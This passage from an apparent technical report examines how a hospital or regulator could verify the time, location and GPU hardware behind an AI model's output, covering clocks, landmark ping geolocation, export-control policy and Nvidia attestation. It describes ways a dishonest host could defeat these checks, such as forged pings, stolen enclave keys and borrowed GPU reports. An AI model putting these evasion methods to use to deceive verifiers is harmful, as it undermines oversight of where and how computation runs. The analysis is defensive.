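A host that could slow the supervisor's clock could also make distant servers look closer, so the choice of clock matters for the location claim too.

### Setting the clock from outside

A TDX or SEV-SNP supervisor can measure eight seconds reliably but has to get the time of day from an outside source, over a network that the host controls. A signature on the reply stops the host from changing the time in it, but not from delaying the reply.

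The Network Time Protocol (NTP), which most computers use, assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. If the host delays only the reply by four seconds, the supervisor attributes half of the delay to each direction and sets its clock two seconds slow.

Since the counter is protected, the supervisor can avoid this assumption. It reads the counter in seconds when it sends the request (c1) and when the reply arrives (c2). The time server must have written its time, T, somewhere between the two. For any later reading c:

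T + (c − c2) ≤ true time ≤ T + (c − c1)

The uncertainty in the time equals the length of the round trip, which might be 40 milliseconds for an ordinary exchange. If the host holds the reply back for four seconds, the uncertainty grows to about four seconds, and the supervisor can discard the reply and try again. The host can prevent the supervisor from learning the time, but can't make it accept a wrong one.

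The clock then drifts by at most 54 milliseconds in an hour without correction, assuming the NTP tolerance of 15 microseconds per second that Bettinger and colleagues adopt.

Roughtime, a protocol that originated at Google, suits this method. The client sends a random number, and the server signs it together with the time and a margin of error, so nobody can replay an old reply. The client can also ask several servers in turn and build each new request from the previous reply. If one server gives a time that contradicts the others, the chain of signed replies proves it. The supervisor could attach this chain to the certificate to give the regulator some evidence of how the clock was set.

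### Dating the certificate for other people

A timestamping authority signs a hash together with the time it received the hash, in a format defined by RFC 3161. If the company sends it the certificate's hash, the resulting token sets an upper bound on when the certificate was created, as the log entry does.

The regulator also wants a lower bound that doesn't depend on the hospital's word about when it chose the nonce. To provide one, the hospital should build the nonce from something that nobody could have predicted. Having an authority stamp the nonce wouldn't help, because the stamp would show only that the nonce existed by 10:00:00, not that it didn't exist earlier.

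An epoch marker can serve this purpose. In one of Birkholz and colleagues' formats, the distributor asks a timestamping authority to stamp a fixed piece of text, so the timestamp isn't tied to any document. The distributor then signs the timestamp. The hospital could hash a fresh signed marker together with its own random number and use the hash as its nonce. If the hospital keeps the marker and the random number, the regulator can later confirm that the nonce is no older than the marker. The regulator still has to trust that the hospital didn't share the prompt earlier.

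A dishonest timestamping authority could sign a token with last month's date, and nobody else would notice. Public logs reduce this risk. A public log regularly publishes a short summary that depends on every entry so far. If its operator inserted a backdated entry, the summaries would no longer match the copies that other people had saved. A log also helps if someone steals the supervisor's signing key in December, because the thief can't add a certificate dated June to June's log.

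However, some logs that record web certificates can take up to 24 hours to publish a new entry. A delay that long would widen the outside window from 12 seconds to a day, and the regulator would have to rely on the supervisor's clock for anything more precise. The company could get a timestamp token immediately and log the certificate afterwards, which would give the regulator a quick bound from one party and later a bound that many people can check.

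### Idle time inside the session

Even with perfect clocks, the certificate covers the sealed session and doesn't show when the workload was busy within it. As Noema's proposal acknowledges, the workload could sit idle until 10:00:07 and compute the answer in two seconds. The hospital therefore can't use the eight seconds to work out how fast the model is or how much computing it paid for. But the workload can't have done more work on the prompt than its hardware could manage in eight seconds.

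## Proving where an output was produced

A processor can measure time but not its own position, so the supervisor has to get the region from outside. The obvious sources are easy to falsify. For example, a company can route its IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet, to servers in any country. Even a genuine address can reveal little about where a machine is. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported that an Israeli security firm had found 32 export-controlled chips on China Telecom's network but couldn't tell where they physically were.

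Satellite positioning works poorly inside data centres, and attackers can imitate the signals. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites researchers who built a GPS spoofer for about $200. The report recommends measuring how long replies take instead. Signals take time to travel, so a quick reply can't have come from far away. Noema's proposal uses the same fact by having the supervisor time its exchanges with servers around the world.

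### From a reply time to a distance

A server at a known place that takes part in such measurements is called a landmark. Suppose a landmark in Frankfurt sends the company's server a message and receives the reply after a time t. The signal covered the distance d twice, at a speed of at most v, so 2d can't exceed v·t:

d ≤ v·t / 2

The server is therefore somewhere inside a circle of that radius around Frankfurt.

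Suppose a request from Frankfurt gets a reply after a 2-millisecond round trip. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, the reply could have come from up to 300 km away. The northern tip of Switzerland is only about 255 km from Frankfurt, so the reply could have come from outside the EU. If we assume the signal travelled no faster than light in ordinary glass fibre, about 200,000 km per second, the radius is 200 km. That circle contains only EU territory, so under this assumption the reply came from within the EU.

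Using fibre speed assumes that the host's signals travel through fibre, but a determined host could use something faster. Light and radio waves travel through air almost as fast as through a vacuum, so a company with a server in Schaffhausen, on the Swiss side of the border, could in principle build a chain of radio links to Frankfurt and answer in less than 2 milliseconds. IAPS considers this plausible for sophisticated adversaries but doubts that it is practical, because switching between fibre and radio at each end adds delay. Using vacuum speed would rule out this kind of cheating, but when IAPS tried it on real ping times, it expected the stricter test to often fail machines that were where their hosts claimed, perhaps more than half the time.

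The choice of speed hardly matters for the hospital's main worry. Singapore is more than 10,000 km from Frankfurt, so a round trip takes at least 67 milliseconds even at the speed of light.

Dark fibre is cable that someone has laid but isn't using. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists it among the ways to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. IAPS puts the rent for one strand at roughly $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. A private line avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet, so it defeats any method that works out distance from typical internet delays. But it doesn't break the bound set by the circle above, because that circle already allows for a perfectly straight cable with no other traffic, and light travels no faster in a rented cable than in any other glass fibre.

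### Combining landmarks

With several landmarks, the server has to be inside all of their circles. Suppose a second landmark, in Amsterdam, gets its reply in 3 milliseconds. At the speed of light in a vacuum, its circle extends 450 km, so it includes London but stops more than 100 km short of Switzerland. The 300 km circle around Frankfurt includes part of Switzerland but none of Britain. Each circle alone includes places outside the EU, but their overlap is entirely inside the EU, and this holds without any assumption about fibre.

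A landmark is most useful when it is close to the server and far from any border that matters. Dublin, for example, is only about 75 km from Northern Ireland. To rule out a server across the border, a single landmark in the centre of Dublin would have to receive a reply within half a millisecond if signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, or three quarters of a millisecond if they are assumed to travel at fibre speed. The landmark would probably have to be in the same city as the server, with a direct connection to the data centre.

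*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes other methods that calculate the most likely location, for example by comparing each delay with past measurements from the same landmark. These can be more precise than overlapping circles, but they rely on slow replies indicating distance, and the host can delay any reply. IAPS cites experiments from 2010 in which added delays moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km and escaped detection 74% of the time.

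With circles, added delay only makes the radius larger. A company that delays its replies therefore cannot prove that its server is in the EU, which hurts only the company. The internet's indirect routes also enlarge the circles for honest machines. IAPS traced a packet that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 km apart. It also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long as one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. Since every exchange gives a valid upper limit on the distance, the verifier can repeat the measurement and keep only the fastest reply.

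An agency looking for smuggled chips has a harder problem than the hospital. A smuggler can delay replies and blame the connection, so a slow reply is no evidence that the chip is outside a forbidden country. IAPS proposes a fixed time limit for each landmark. If a chip takes longer than that to reply, the agency treats it as unaccounted for and investigates.

### Who measures the time

Time the server spends composing its answer counts as travel time. If the landmark had to wait 25 milliseconds for a hardware report, about as long as one took in the *Laminator* tests, the radius would grow by 3,750 km at vacuum speed. Even the fastest software signature in those tests, at 0.2 milliseconds, would add 30 km, a large distance on the scale of Dublin.

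The two sides should therefore do the slow cryptography beforehand. They can agree on a shared secret over an attested connection, and then exchange only short messages while the clock is running:

challenge = nonce

reply = Code(shared secret, challenge)

Computing such a code takes microseconds. Afterwards, whichever side held the clock signs a record of the result.

In Noema's design, the supervisor sends the challenge to the landmark and times the reply with its own clock. A slow clock could therefore make the circle too small. With the TPM clock described earlier at its slowest setting, a 3-millisecond trip would appear to take about 2 milliseconds. Disguising Singapore as Frankfurt would take a clock running more than thirty times too slow. The protected counters in TDX and SEV-SNP are meant to prevent both slowdowns. A badly timed pause could also make the circle too small, so the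 supervisor should again read its counter before sending the challenge and after receiving the reply. A pause can then only lengthen the measured time.

The other weakness is that replies can be forged. An ordinary ping returns the data it was sent, so a device in the Singapore data centre could intercept the supervisor's ping and return it at once. The supervisor would then calculate that it was very close to Frankfurt. The shared secret prevents this as long as the host can't get the landmark's keys. A host that had the keys could run a copy of the landmark in the next rack. IAPS warns that landmarks that an adversary can physically reach are at particular risk, and cites a study in which control of a third of the landmarks shifted the calculated location by about 700 km.

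If the landmark does the timing instead, the host's clock doesn't matter. The company could put a small computer in Frankfurt to receive the challenges, but that computer doesn't have the secret, and forwarding each challenge to Singapore would take at least 67 milliseconds. The attack works only if the Frankfurt computer can produce the right code by itself, which depends on who holds the chip's key. Anyone with a copy of the key can pose as the enclave and agree on a secret with the landmark.

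In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel consider this the main gap in current proposals, because an adversary with physical access may be able to extract a chip's keys. They suggest recognising each GPU by its physical quirks instead. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes stronger physical protection for the key and argues that this would make location checks much more trustworthy than they can be on existing chips.

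A stolen key does just as much damage when the supervisor does the timing, because the thief can sign a false region. Having the landmark do the timing therefore removes one weakness without adding another. It also gives the regulator better evidence. The landmark can sign a statement that the holder of a certain key replied within 2 milliseconds at 9:14, and the regulator can check that statement a year later without trusting the supervisor's clock.

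However, a device that does its own timing offers more privacy, because it can keep the result secret and report only that it is in a permitted area. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes the privacy loss when landmarks do the timing as modest in most cases, because timing from a distant landmark typically reveals no more than the country, and the device can delay its replies until they only just confirm the region.

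The hospital seems better off with a landmark that measures the response time itself and is run by someone other than the company. The hospital could even run one itself. IAPS tentatively estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to keep in a data centre.

### Measured accuracy

IAPS illustrated the method with published ping times to a single landmark in Osaka. From a data centre in Tokyo, about 400 km away, the one-way time was 4.665 milliseconds. At fibre speed, that gives a radius of 933 km around Osaka, which falls just short of China. From Shanghai, about 1,400 km away, the time was 24.24 milliseconds and the radius 4,848 km, so a chip's owner there could not have shown that the chip was outside China. One landmark was enough to distinguish the two cases, although both radii were more than twice the true distance. The smaller circle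 included part of North Korea, but IAPS dismissed that location because the country has so few connections to the outside world.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, ran trials on GPUs they rented as ordinary customers. In one trial, they measured network delay from a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia to 48 landmarks around the world, 30 of which gave a result. In two other trials, they measured delay to the rented machine from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices in homes, offices and data centres. All the radii assume that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre.

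| Trial | Landmarks that gave a result | Smallest circle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, IAPS | 1 | 933 km | China ruled out |
| Shanghai, IAPS | 1 | 4,848 km | China not ruled out |
| Sofia, Alpay and Alpay | 30 | 3,168 km | Nine false sites rejected, Reykjavik accepted |
| Nvidia V100, Alpay and Alpay | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site; all 11 false sites rejected |
| Nvidia B200, Alpay and Alpay | 169 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site; all 11 false sites rejected |

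The number of landmarks matters less than how close the nearest one is. The V100 and the B200 had almost the same number, but the B200's nearest replied in 0.79 milliseconds. One of the 169 devices in that trial reported a time that was impossibly short for its registered position, presumably because its owner had registered the wrong place. Alpay and Alpay discarded it because it contradicted all the others. That is reasonable for an honest mistake, but a host that controlled many landmarks could make the honest ones look like the outliers.

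These results are good enough to catch a server on the wrong continent, but they are weaker evidence that the method can enforce a border. The false sites in the Sofia trial were mostly on other continents. Sofia is also only about 50 km from Serbia, so even the B200's 79 km circle wouldn't prove that a server there was in the EU. The errors were measured from the site the provider claimed, which nobody independently verified, and no provider in the trials was trying to cheat.

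Another problem with using these trials to prove a GPU's location is that the B200 timings came from connections to an open network port, which a front-end computer could answer while the GPU worked somewhere else. Alpay and Alpay put the timings and a physical fingerprint of the GPU into one certificate and argue that this defeats such relays. But hashing two measurements together doesn't show that they came from the same machine. To show that, the timed reply would have to depend on the fingerprint or on a key inside the chip.

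Developers have also built a basic version that uses the H100's own keys, according to Avellar and Grunewald, who don't give its accuracy.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia has built its own version. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it before its release as an optional program that data centre operators install to monitor the health and inventory of their GPUs. It uses recent chips' confidential-computing features and estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to support its Blackwell generation first and was looking into the older Hopper and Ampere chips. China's cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether such features could serve as backdoors, which the company denies.

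On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that its Fleet Intelligence tool, until then optional, would become mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reported that the tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* added that the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia would also inspect shipments after they arrived. Nvidia hasn't said what happens to a customer that refuses.

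TechRadar dates Fleet Intelligence to 2025, but Tom's Hardware wrote in October 2026 that Nvidia had yet to release its location tool. Both could be right if Nvidia released the monitoring features before the location tool.

As described, the tool wouldn't give the hospital its proof. Nvidia runs the landmarks, and the results go to operators and US auditors. The hospital would need a signed statement about the particular enclave that answered its prompt. Nvidia could add one fairly easily, since the landmarks and the keys already exist, but the hospital would then depend on Nvidia for the location as well as the chip's identity.

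### The Chip Security Act

The political demand for proof of location comes from chip smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia calls the problem insignificant and told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases involved less than 0.5% of its products.

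The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check for exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip sent abroad within a year of the bill becoming law. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks, as far as practicable and using techniques feasible at the time, on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern".

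Under the bill, Commerce would choose the mechanism, which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. It wouldn't have to choose delay measurement, since periodic inspections at the buyer's site would also qualify. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, attestations by companies and ping-based signals as the options, and describes pings as the toughest.

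The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports ping-based checks, replied that Nvidia itself had said software-based location verification was technically feasible to develop, and that prototypes already ran on H100s. In November, Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. They didn't put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when reporters asked it to confirm.

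The objection that location checks are infeasible has become hard to defend now that Nvidia requires its own customers to run such a tool. The objection that they are untested is stronger, because the published trials involved cooperative machines and a smuggler would not cooperate. Supporters mostly accept that a capable adversary could get around the checks. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a mechanism is still useful if it makes evasion more expensive. They also point out that smugglers can divert a chip before anyone installs it, and that better timing would not help because a chip in a crate or a warehouse can't answer pings.

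Inspections have problems too. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" visits needn't be random or at short notice, which gives the owner time to move things around. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 case in which US prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro set up dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to stand in for machines already in China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a law firm during the inspection.

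Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the options, and Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explained the results to Tavenner. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and judged that only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently qualify. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did, though this result depends on the simulation's assumptions about smugglers. Feldgoise said that pings have serious limitations, but he would still use them first and send inspectors to follow up.

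Cost estimates have risen. In 2024, IAPS expected that a few dozen landmarks would cover the world and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate less than $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even the higher figure is small compared with the profits from selling the chips.

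The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The House committee had passed it unanimously in March, and by 11 November the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Unnamed sources told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that House and Senate leaders had then approved adding it to the final defence package with little change to the text. They said Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December. Congress had not yet published or passed the package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

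### Where the chip is and where the work happened

An export official checking which country a chip is in may need to check only every few weeks, because shipping a server abroad takes days. The hospital needs to know where one computation happened, but landmarks locate only the server, so it also needs the seal to show that the server didn't send the work elsewhere.

The measurement also has to locate the enclave that produced the output, at the time it produced it. The key that the supervisor uses to answer the landmark should be the one that signs the certificate, or should lead back to it. Otherwise the company could have one server answer the landmark and another answer the hospital. The enclave could also move while the server stays put, because operators can move a running virtual machine from one computer to another. TDX and SEV-SNP reports show whether the virtual machine may be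 moved, so the hospital can refuse any enclave that allows it. The seal's opening and closing statements also both give the location. If the supervisor takes a new measurement for each, the company could run the enclave elsewhere undetected only by moving it out and back within the eight seconds of the seal.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Export officials have started to treat this as a separate problem. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access, arguing that buyers could otherwise get around chip restrictions by renting computing from data centres in third countries.

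Noema suggests locating the user in the same way for its capability totals by country. The user's computer would time its own exchanges with landmarks and include the result in the request. This is much weaker than locating the server, because someone in a restricted country could rent a cheap machine in Frankfurt, let it answer the landmarks, and type prompts into it from home. The measurement would correctly locate the rented machine but not the person using it. Nobody can seal off a customer to prevent this, and the customer's connection to the rented machine looks like any other internet traffic.

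## Proving which chips were available

A landmark can show that a server is in Dublin, but it can't identify the chips inside. The hospital asked for a specific GPU, and the company may have older, cheaper ones in the same rack.

### Serial numbers and fused keys

Every data centre GPU has a serial number, but the number isn't secret, so anyone who has read it once can repeat it. Programs read it through the driver, the software that the operating system uses to control the chip. On an ordinary server the company controls the driver, so an administrator can alter it to return any number the hospital expects. The men in the Super Micro case allegedly needed only to copy labels onto dummy machines.

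A secret key inside the chip is much harder to imitate, because the chip can use it to sign a fresh nonce. To produce a valid signature, the company would have to extract the key or get the real GPU to sign.

Nvidia fuses a key of this kind into each GPU during manufacture and says that software, firmware and the host never have access to it. Alpay and Alpay point out that the feature needs a data centre chip in a server with an enclave, so someone who rents a consumer card cannot use it.

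### From the fused key to Nvidia's verdict

Nvidia publishes only an outline of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest on an H100 by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip. For the hospital, the chain would run like this:

1. **The GPU starts from code that nobody can change after manufacture.** Before the next piece of firmware runs, the GPU checks Nvidia's signature on it.
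2. **The GPU derives its attestation key.** It mixes a fused secret with measurements of the firmware, so different firmware gives a different key.
3. **The fused identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.** Four more certificates connect this one to Nvidia: one for the device, one for the authority that signed it, one for the chip model, and Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks Nvidia's online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
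4. **The GPU signs a report.** The report has 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also gives the driver and firmware versions.
5. **The verifier compares the hashes with reference values.** It downloads Nvidia's signed lists for those versions and looks for a mismatch.
6. **The verifier reaches a verdict.** The hospital can leave steps 3 to 5 to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed result.

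Intel's (2026) documentation for its Trust Authority verification service includes a sample result that lists, for each GPU, the chip model, a 48-digit device identifier, the nonce, whether debug mode is off, and whether the measurements matched. The hospital should record the device identifier instead of the attestation key, since a firmware update may change the key. The device certificates in the sample expire on 31 December 9999, so a GPU whose key has leaked will keep passing verification until Nvidia revokes its certificate.

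In this arrangement, Nvidia certifies the keys, publishes the reference values, maintains the revocation list and issues the verdict. Intel offers a local verifier that can issue the verdict instead, but it still needs Nvidia's reference values and revocation data.

### Tying the GPU to the enclave

A valid GPU report shows that a genuine H100 with known firmware responded to a challenge. It contains nothing about the hospital's prompt or the answer, so the company could attest an H100 and then produce the answer without it. The enclave on the main processor loads the model, sends the GPU its instructions, collects the results and turns them into text. Intel's documentation therefore warns that a GPU on its own is not a complete enclave. *C8s* (2026), a design for running enclaves on clusters of servers, likewise treats the main processor as the trust anchor and puts the GPU's evidence into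 a combined report for each server.

The GPU report doesn't show that the driver is trustworthy either. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security firm CENSUS, explains that the GPU measures the firmware the driver loads into it, but not the driver. A malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted session between the enclave and the GPU, so the measurements on the main processor's side have to cover the driver. This is easy to miss because Nvidia's verdict lists a driver version among the things that passed.

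The supervisor can join the two reports by putting a hash of one inside the other:

GPU report = Sign(GPU's attestation key; firmware measurements, nonce)

enclave report = Sign(processor's attestation key; measurement, Hash(nonce, GPU report, public key))

The second signature shows only that the enclave had the GPU report. For the hospital to conclude that the enclave also had access to the GPU, the supervisor must request the report over the same encrypted session that will carry the work. Otherwise the host, which controls the wiring between the processor and the GPU, could pass the request to a GPU in another server.

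CENSUS tried to join the two kinds of evidence on Google Cloud in early 2025, with Intel TDX and H100s that Google offered in a private preview. Intel's service for checking both together didn't work there at the time, so CENSUS chained the checks by hand:

1. The client sends a nonce. The server creates a key and a certificate, and returns an Intel report that covers the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
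2. The client checks the report. It then opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server presents the same certificate.
3. Over this connection, the server attests its GPU and returns Nvidia's verdict.

The chain showed the client that the same enclave had passed the first check and delivered the GPU verdict. But the server chose the GPU's nonce, so the client had to rely on the server's code to ensure that the verdict was fresh. The client could at least check that code's measurement.

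The main processor's half of the evidence also had gaps. CENSUS matched some of the enclave's measurements against values it computed from a public Ubuntu image. It couldn't do this for Intel's TDX module, because Intel offered no way to reproduce the build, or for the virtual machine's firmware, because Google didn't publish the source. The virtual machine also crashed with a newer Nvidia driver than the one in the deployment guide.

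### Borrowed GPU reports

In October 2025, researchers announced *TEE.fail*, an attack that extracts attestation keys from Intel and AMD servers by physical means and also exploits a weakness in the GPU evidence. Goodin (2025) reported in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that Nvidia's GPU reports are not bound to the particular virtual machine that uses the GPU. An attacker can therefore obtain a valid report from a genuine GPU and present it as evidence about a different machine. If the attacker also uses a stolen processor key to forge the enclave's evidence, they can run an AI workload with no protection while users see valid evidence for both the enclave and the GPU.

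The hospital can read the supervisor's code to confirm that, in a secure enclave, it wouldn't present a borrowed GPU report. But someone who can forge enclave reports can use them to authenticate any GPU report. The hospital can therefore trust the GPU's evidence only as much as it trusts the processor's evidence that accompanies it.

A borrowed report carries the identifier of the GPU it came from, so a report from a rented chip wouldn't satisfy a hospital that expects one particular H100. The company would have to borrow from that H100, which it may well own and keep in another building. Public logs could expose some of this cheating. If supervisors in two servers both record exclusive use of one GPU during the same eight seconds, at least one certificate is false.

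### Combined reports and hardware links

Intel now supports combined attestation for H100s and B200s. Its client software collects evidence from the enclave and the GPU separately. Intel's service checks the enclave's evidence, forwards the GPU's to Nvidia, and returns one signed token with both results. This saves the hospital some work. But according to the documentation, the GPU can be "local or remote", so a valid token showing that both parts passed doesn't by itself show that they belong to the same machine.

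*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) proposes a tighter arrangement for renting servers from strangers. The enclave first obtains the GPU report, then puts it and details of the server into the free field of the Intel report, so that one signature covers everything. In practice, only a hash of this data fits in the field. The design also requires every later attestation request to come from the same IP address, which makes it harder to copy the machine's disk and start it elsewhere. This gives little protection against a company that controls how traffic to its own IP addresses is routed.

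The supervisor could also try to link the GPU to the enclave by giving the GPU a nonce computed from the enclave's public key. This doesn't help against an attacker with a stolen processor key, because a GPU signs any nonce it receives, so a borrowed GPU would sign this one too.

Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO are hardware changes that let a GPU read an enclave's memory directly. At present it can't, so the driver encrypts data and leaves it in a staging buffer in ordinary memory, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. With the new technologies, a trusted component on the processor's side checks the GPU's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the virtual machine. If the virtual machine accepts the evidence, the GPU gets direct access over a link that the hardware encrypts. This would make it much harder for the host to substitute another GPU underneath an honest supervisor,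 and the proof would depend less on the driver. The processor would still sign the final report, though, so an attacker with a stolen processor key could still forge it.

These encrypted links weren't in general use by mid-2026. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's driver 590 supported only staging buffers, on both Hopper (H100) and Blackwell (B200) chips. Linux first supported encrypted links to devices in February 2026. In June, Asad and Grunseid tested eight B200s with a later driver and found that they still used staging buffers (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). On the published evidence, the gap remains on current chips, and combined reports close it only for a verifier who can trust the processor's key.

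### What outsiders could and couldn't inspect

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, used a server with AMD processors and eight H100s, and attached one of the H100s to an enclave. They could add recording code to the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver, but could only observe the closed parts from outside.

One test simulated a dishonest administrator trying to read the GPU's control registers from the host, at all 4,194,304 positions. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero, which is good evidence that Nvidia's internal firewall works. But 1,042 positions still returned values, and Nvidia hasn't documented what most of these registers do.

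Gu and colleagues also examined the management commands that the driver sends to the GPU. The driver encrypts the commands but leaves the queue's bookkeeping readable, and a host could alter it to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers say this may partly undermine the integrity of execution, though they didn't show that it could change a model's answer. They reported all their findings to Nvidia.

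Gu and colleagues could establish least about the path that matters most to the hospital, which runs through CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. CUDA sends the GPU its data and starts the computations, and much of it is closed-source. They saw it collect encryption keys from the driver, but they listed its confidentiality and integrity as unknown. Asad and Grunseid recorded 17,505 decryption calls while copying 8.25 gibibytes from a B200. Those calls covered 8.44 gibibytes, so the bulk data did travel encrypted.

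Even which component signs the report is uncertain. An Nvidia talk identified one small processor on the chip as the signer, but Nvidia's patents identify another. The discrepancy doesn't affect security, since both are inside the trusted part of the GPU, but it shows how little a verifier can confirm independently.

### What confidential mode costs

Schnabl and colleagues expected inference on GPUs with enclave support to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. Measured losses of throughput are far smaller:

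| Test, with confidential mode on | Measured by | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| One B200, adapted software | Asad and Grunseid | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| One B200, unmodified software | Asad and Grunseid | 34–39% |
| Four B200s, 229-billion-parameter model | Asad and Grunseid | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, same model | Asad and Grunseid | About 3% |
| Eight B200s, same model, short answers | Asad and Grunseid | About 14% |
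| Eight B200s, training | Asad and Grunseid | 10–13% |
| B300s, 397-billion-parameter model | Nvidia | 1.0–7.5% |

Nvidia calls its result nearly identical performance, "up to 98%", which is fair for most of its settings but not for the worst. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so both sources have a stake in the results. Asad and Grunseid do explain their method well. They ran every test twice on the same machine and changed only the confidential settings.

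Most of the avoidable loss comes from how often the processor submits work to the GPU. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each submission. A model with 9 billion parameters, running on vLLM, needed about 185 submissions for each generation step. This added 2.28 milliseconds to a 4.51-millisecond step and cut throughput by a third. Recording the whole step once and replaying it as a single submission removes nearly all of this overhead. In a synthetic test, it cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%. The 34–39% loss in the table has a related cause. The unmodified software fetched each new word from the GPU while the next computation ran, and in confidential mode the GPU had to pause.

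The loss is larger for short answers because the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while they process the prompt, and a long answer spreads that overhead over more words. The 14% figure is for answers of 256 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, the loss was about 1%. For the hospital's two-line answers, the loss would be at the high end.

None of these figures include attestation. Nvidia says it typically happens once, at start-up, and so adds nothing to later requests. The GPU report behind the hospital's answer today may therefore be weeks old. The encrypted session offers some protection, since a replacement GPU wouldn't have the session's keys. The supervisor could also attest the GPU again every hour, as it can with its own signing key.

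### Models that span many GPUs

The first software for confidential H100s limited each enclave to one GPU. A later mode, Protected PCIe, lets one enclave use several, but it encrypts only the traffic between the processor and the GPUs. The GPUs exchange data with each other over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, and this traffic is left unencrypted for speed. Someone with access to those links could read a patient's details, or change the answer by altering the intermediate results.

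Blackwell GPUs also encrypt NVLink traffic, for up to eight GPUs. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, this reduced raw bandwidth by 11% to 18% and increased the time for a small message from 3.7 microseconds to about 14.5. How much a model slows down depends on how it divides its work. When several GPUs share each layer's attention computation (the step that relates the words of a text to each other), they have to exchange results constantly, and the slowdown grew from 9% to 14.5% as prompts got longer. In a different model that gave each GPU its own requests for that step, the slowdown shrank from 11% to 2%. The company may also benefit from using fewer chips. On the 229-billion-parameter model, four B200s gave 94% of the throughput of eight, with about half the slowdown from encryption.

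Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs in one request. The token has one pass-or-fail result for the group and a separate entry for each GPU. A hospital that checks only the group result learns that every listed chip is genuine, but not which chips they are, so its verifier has to read each GPU's identifier.

Larger models need several servers, so the certificate has to combine the lists of GPUs from each server. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder in confidential mode.

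### At most this hardware

Noema's proposal has the host prove that an output came from one unique chip. The GPU evidence supports only the weaker claim that the chip was available to the workload. During the seal, the workload had access only to this hardware, but it may have used a tenth of the GPU's capacity, or none if it returned a stored reply.

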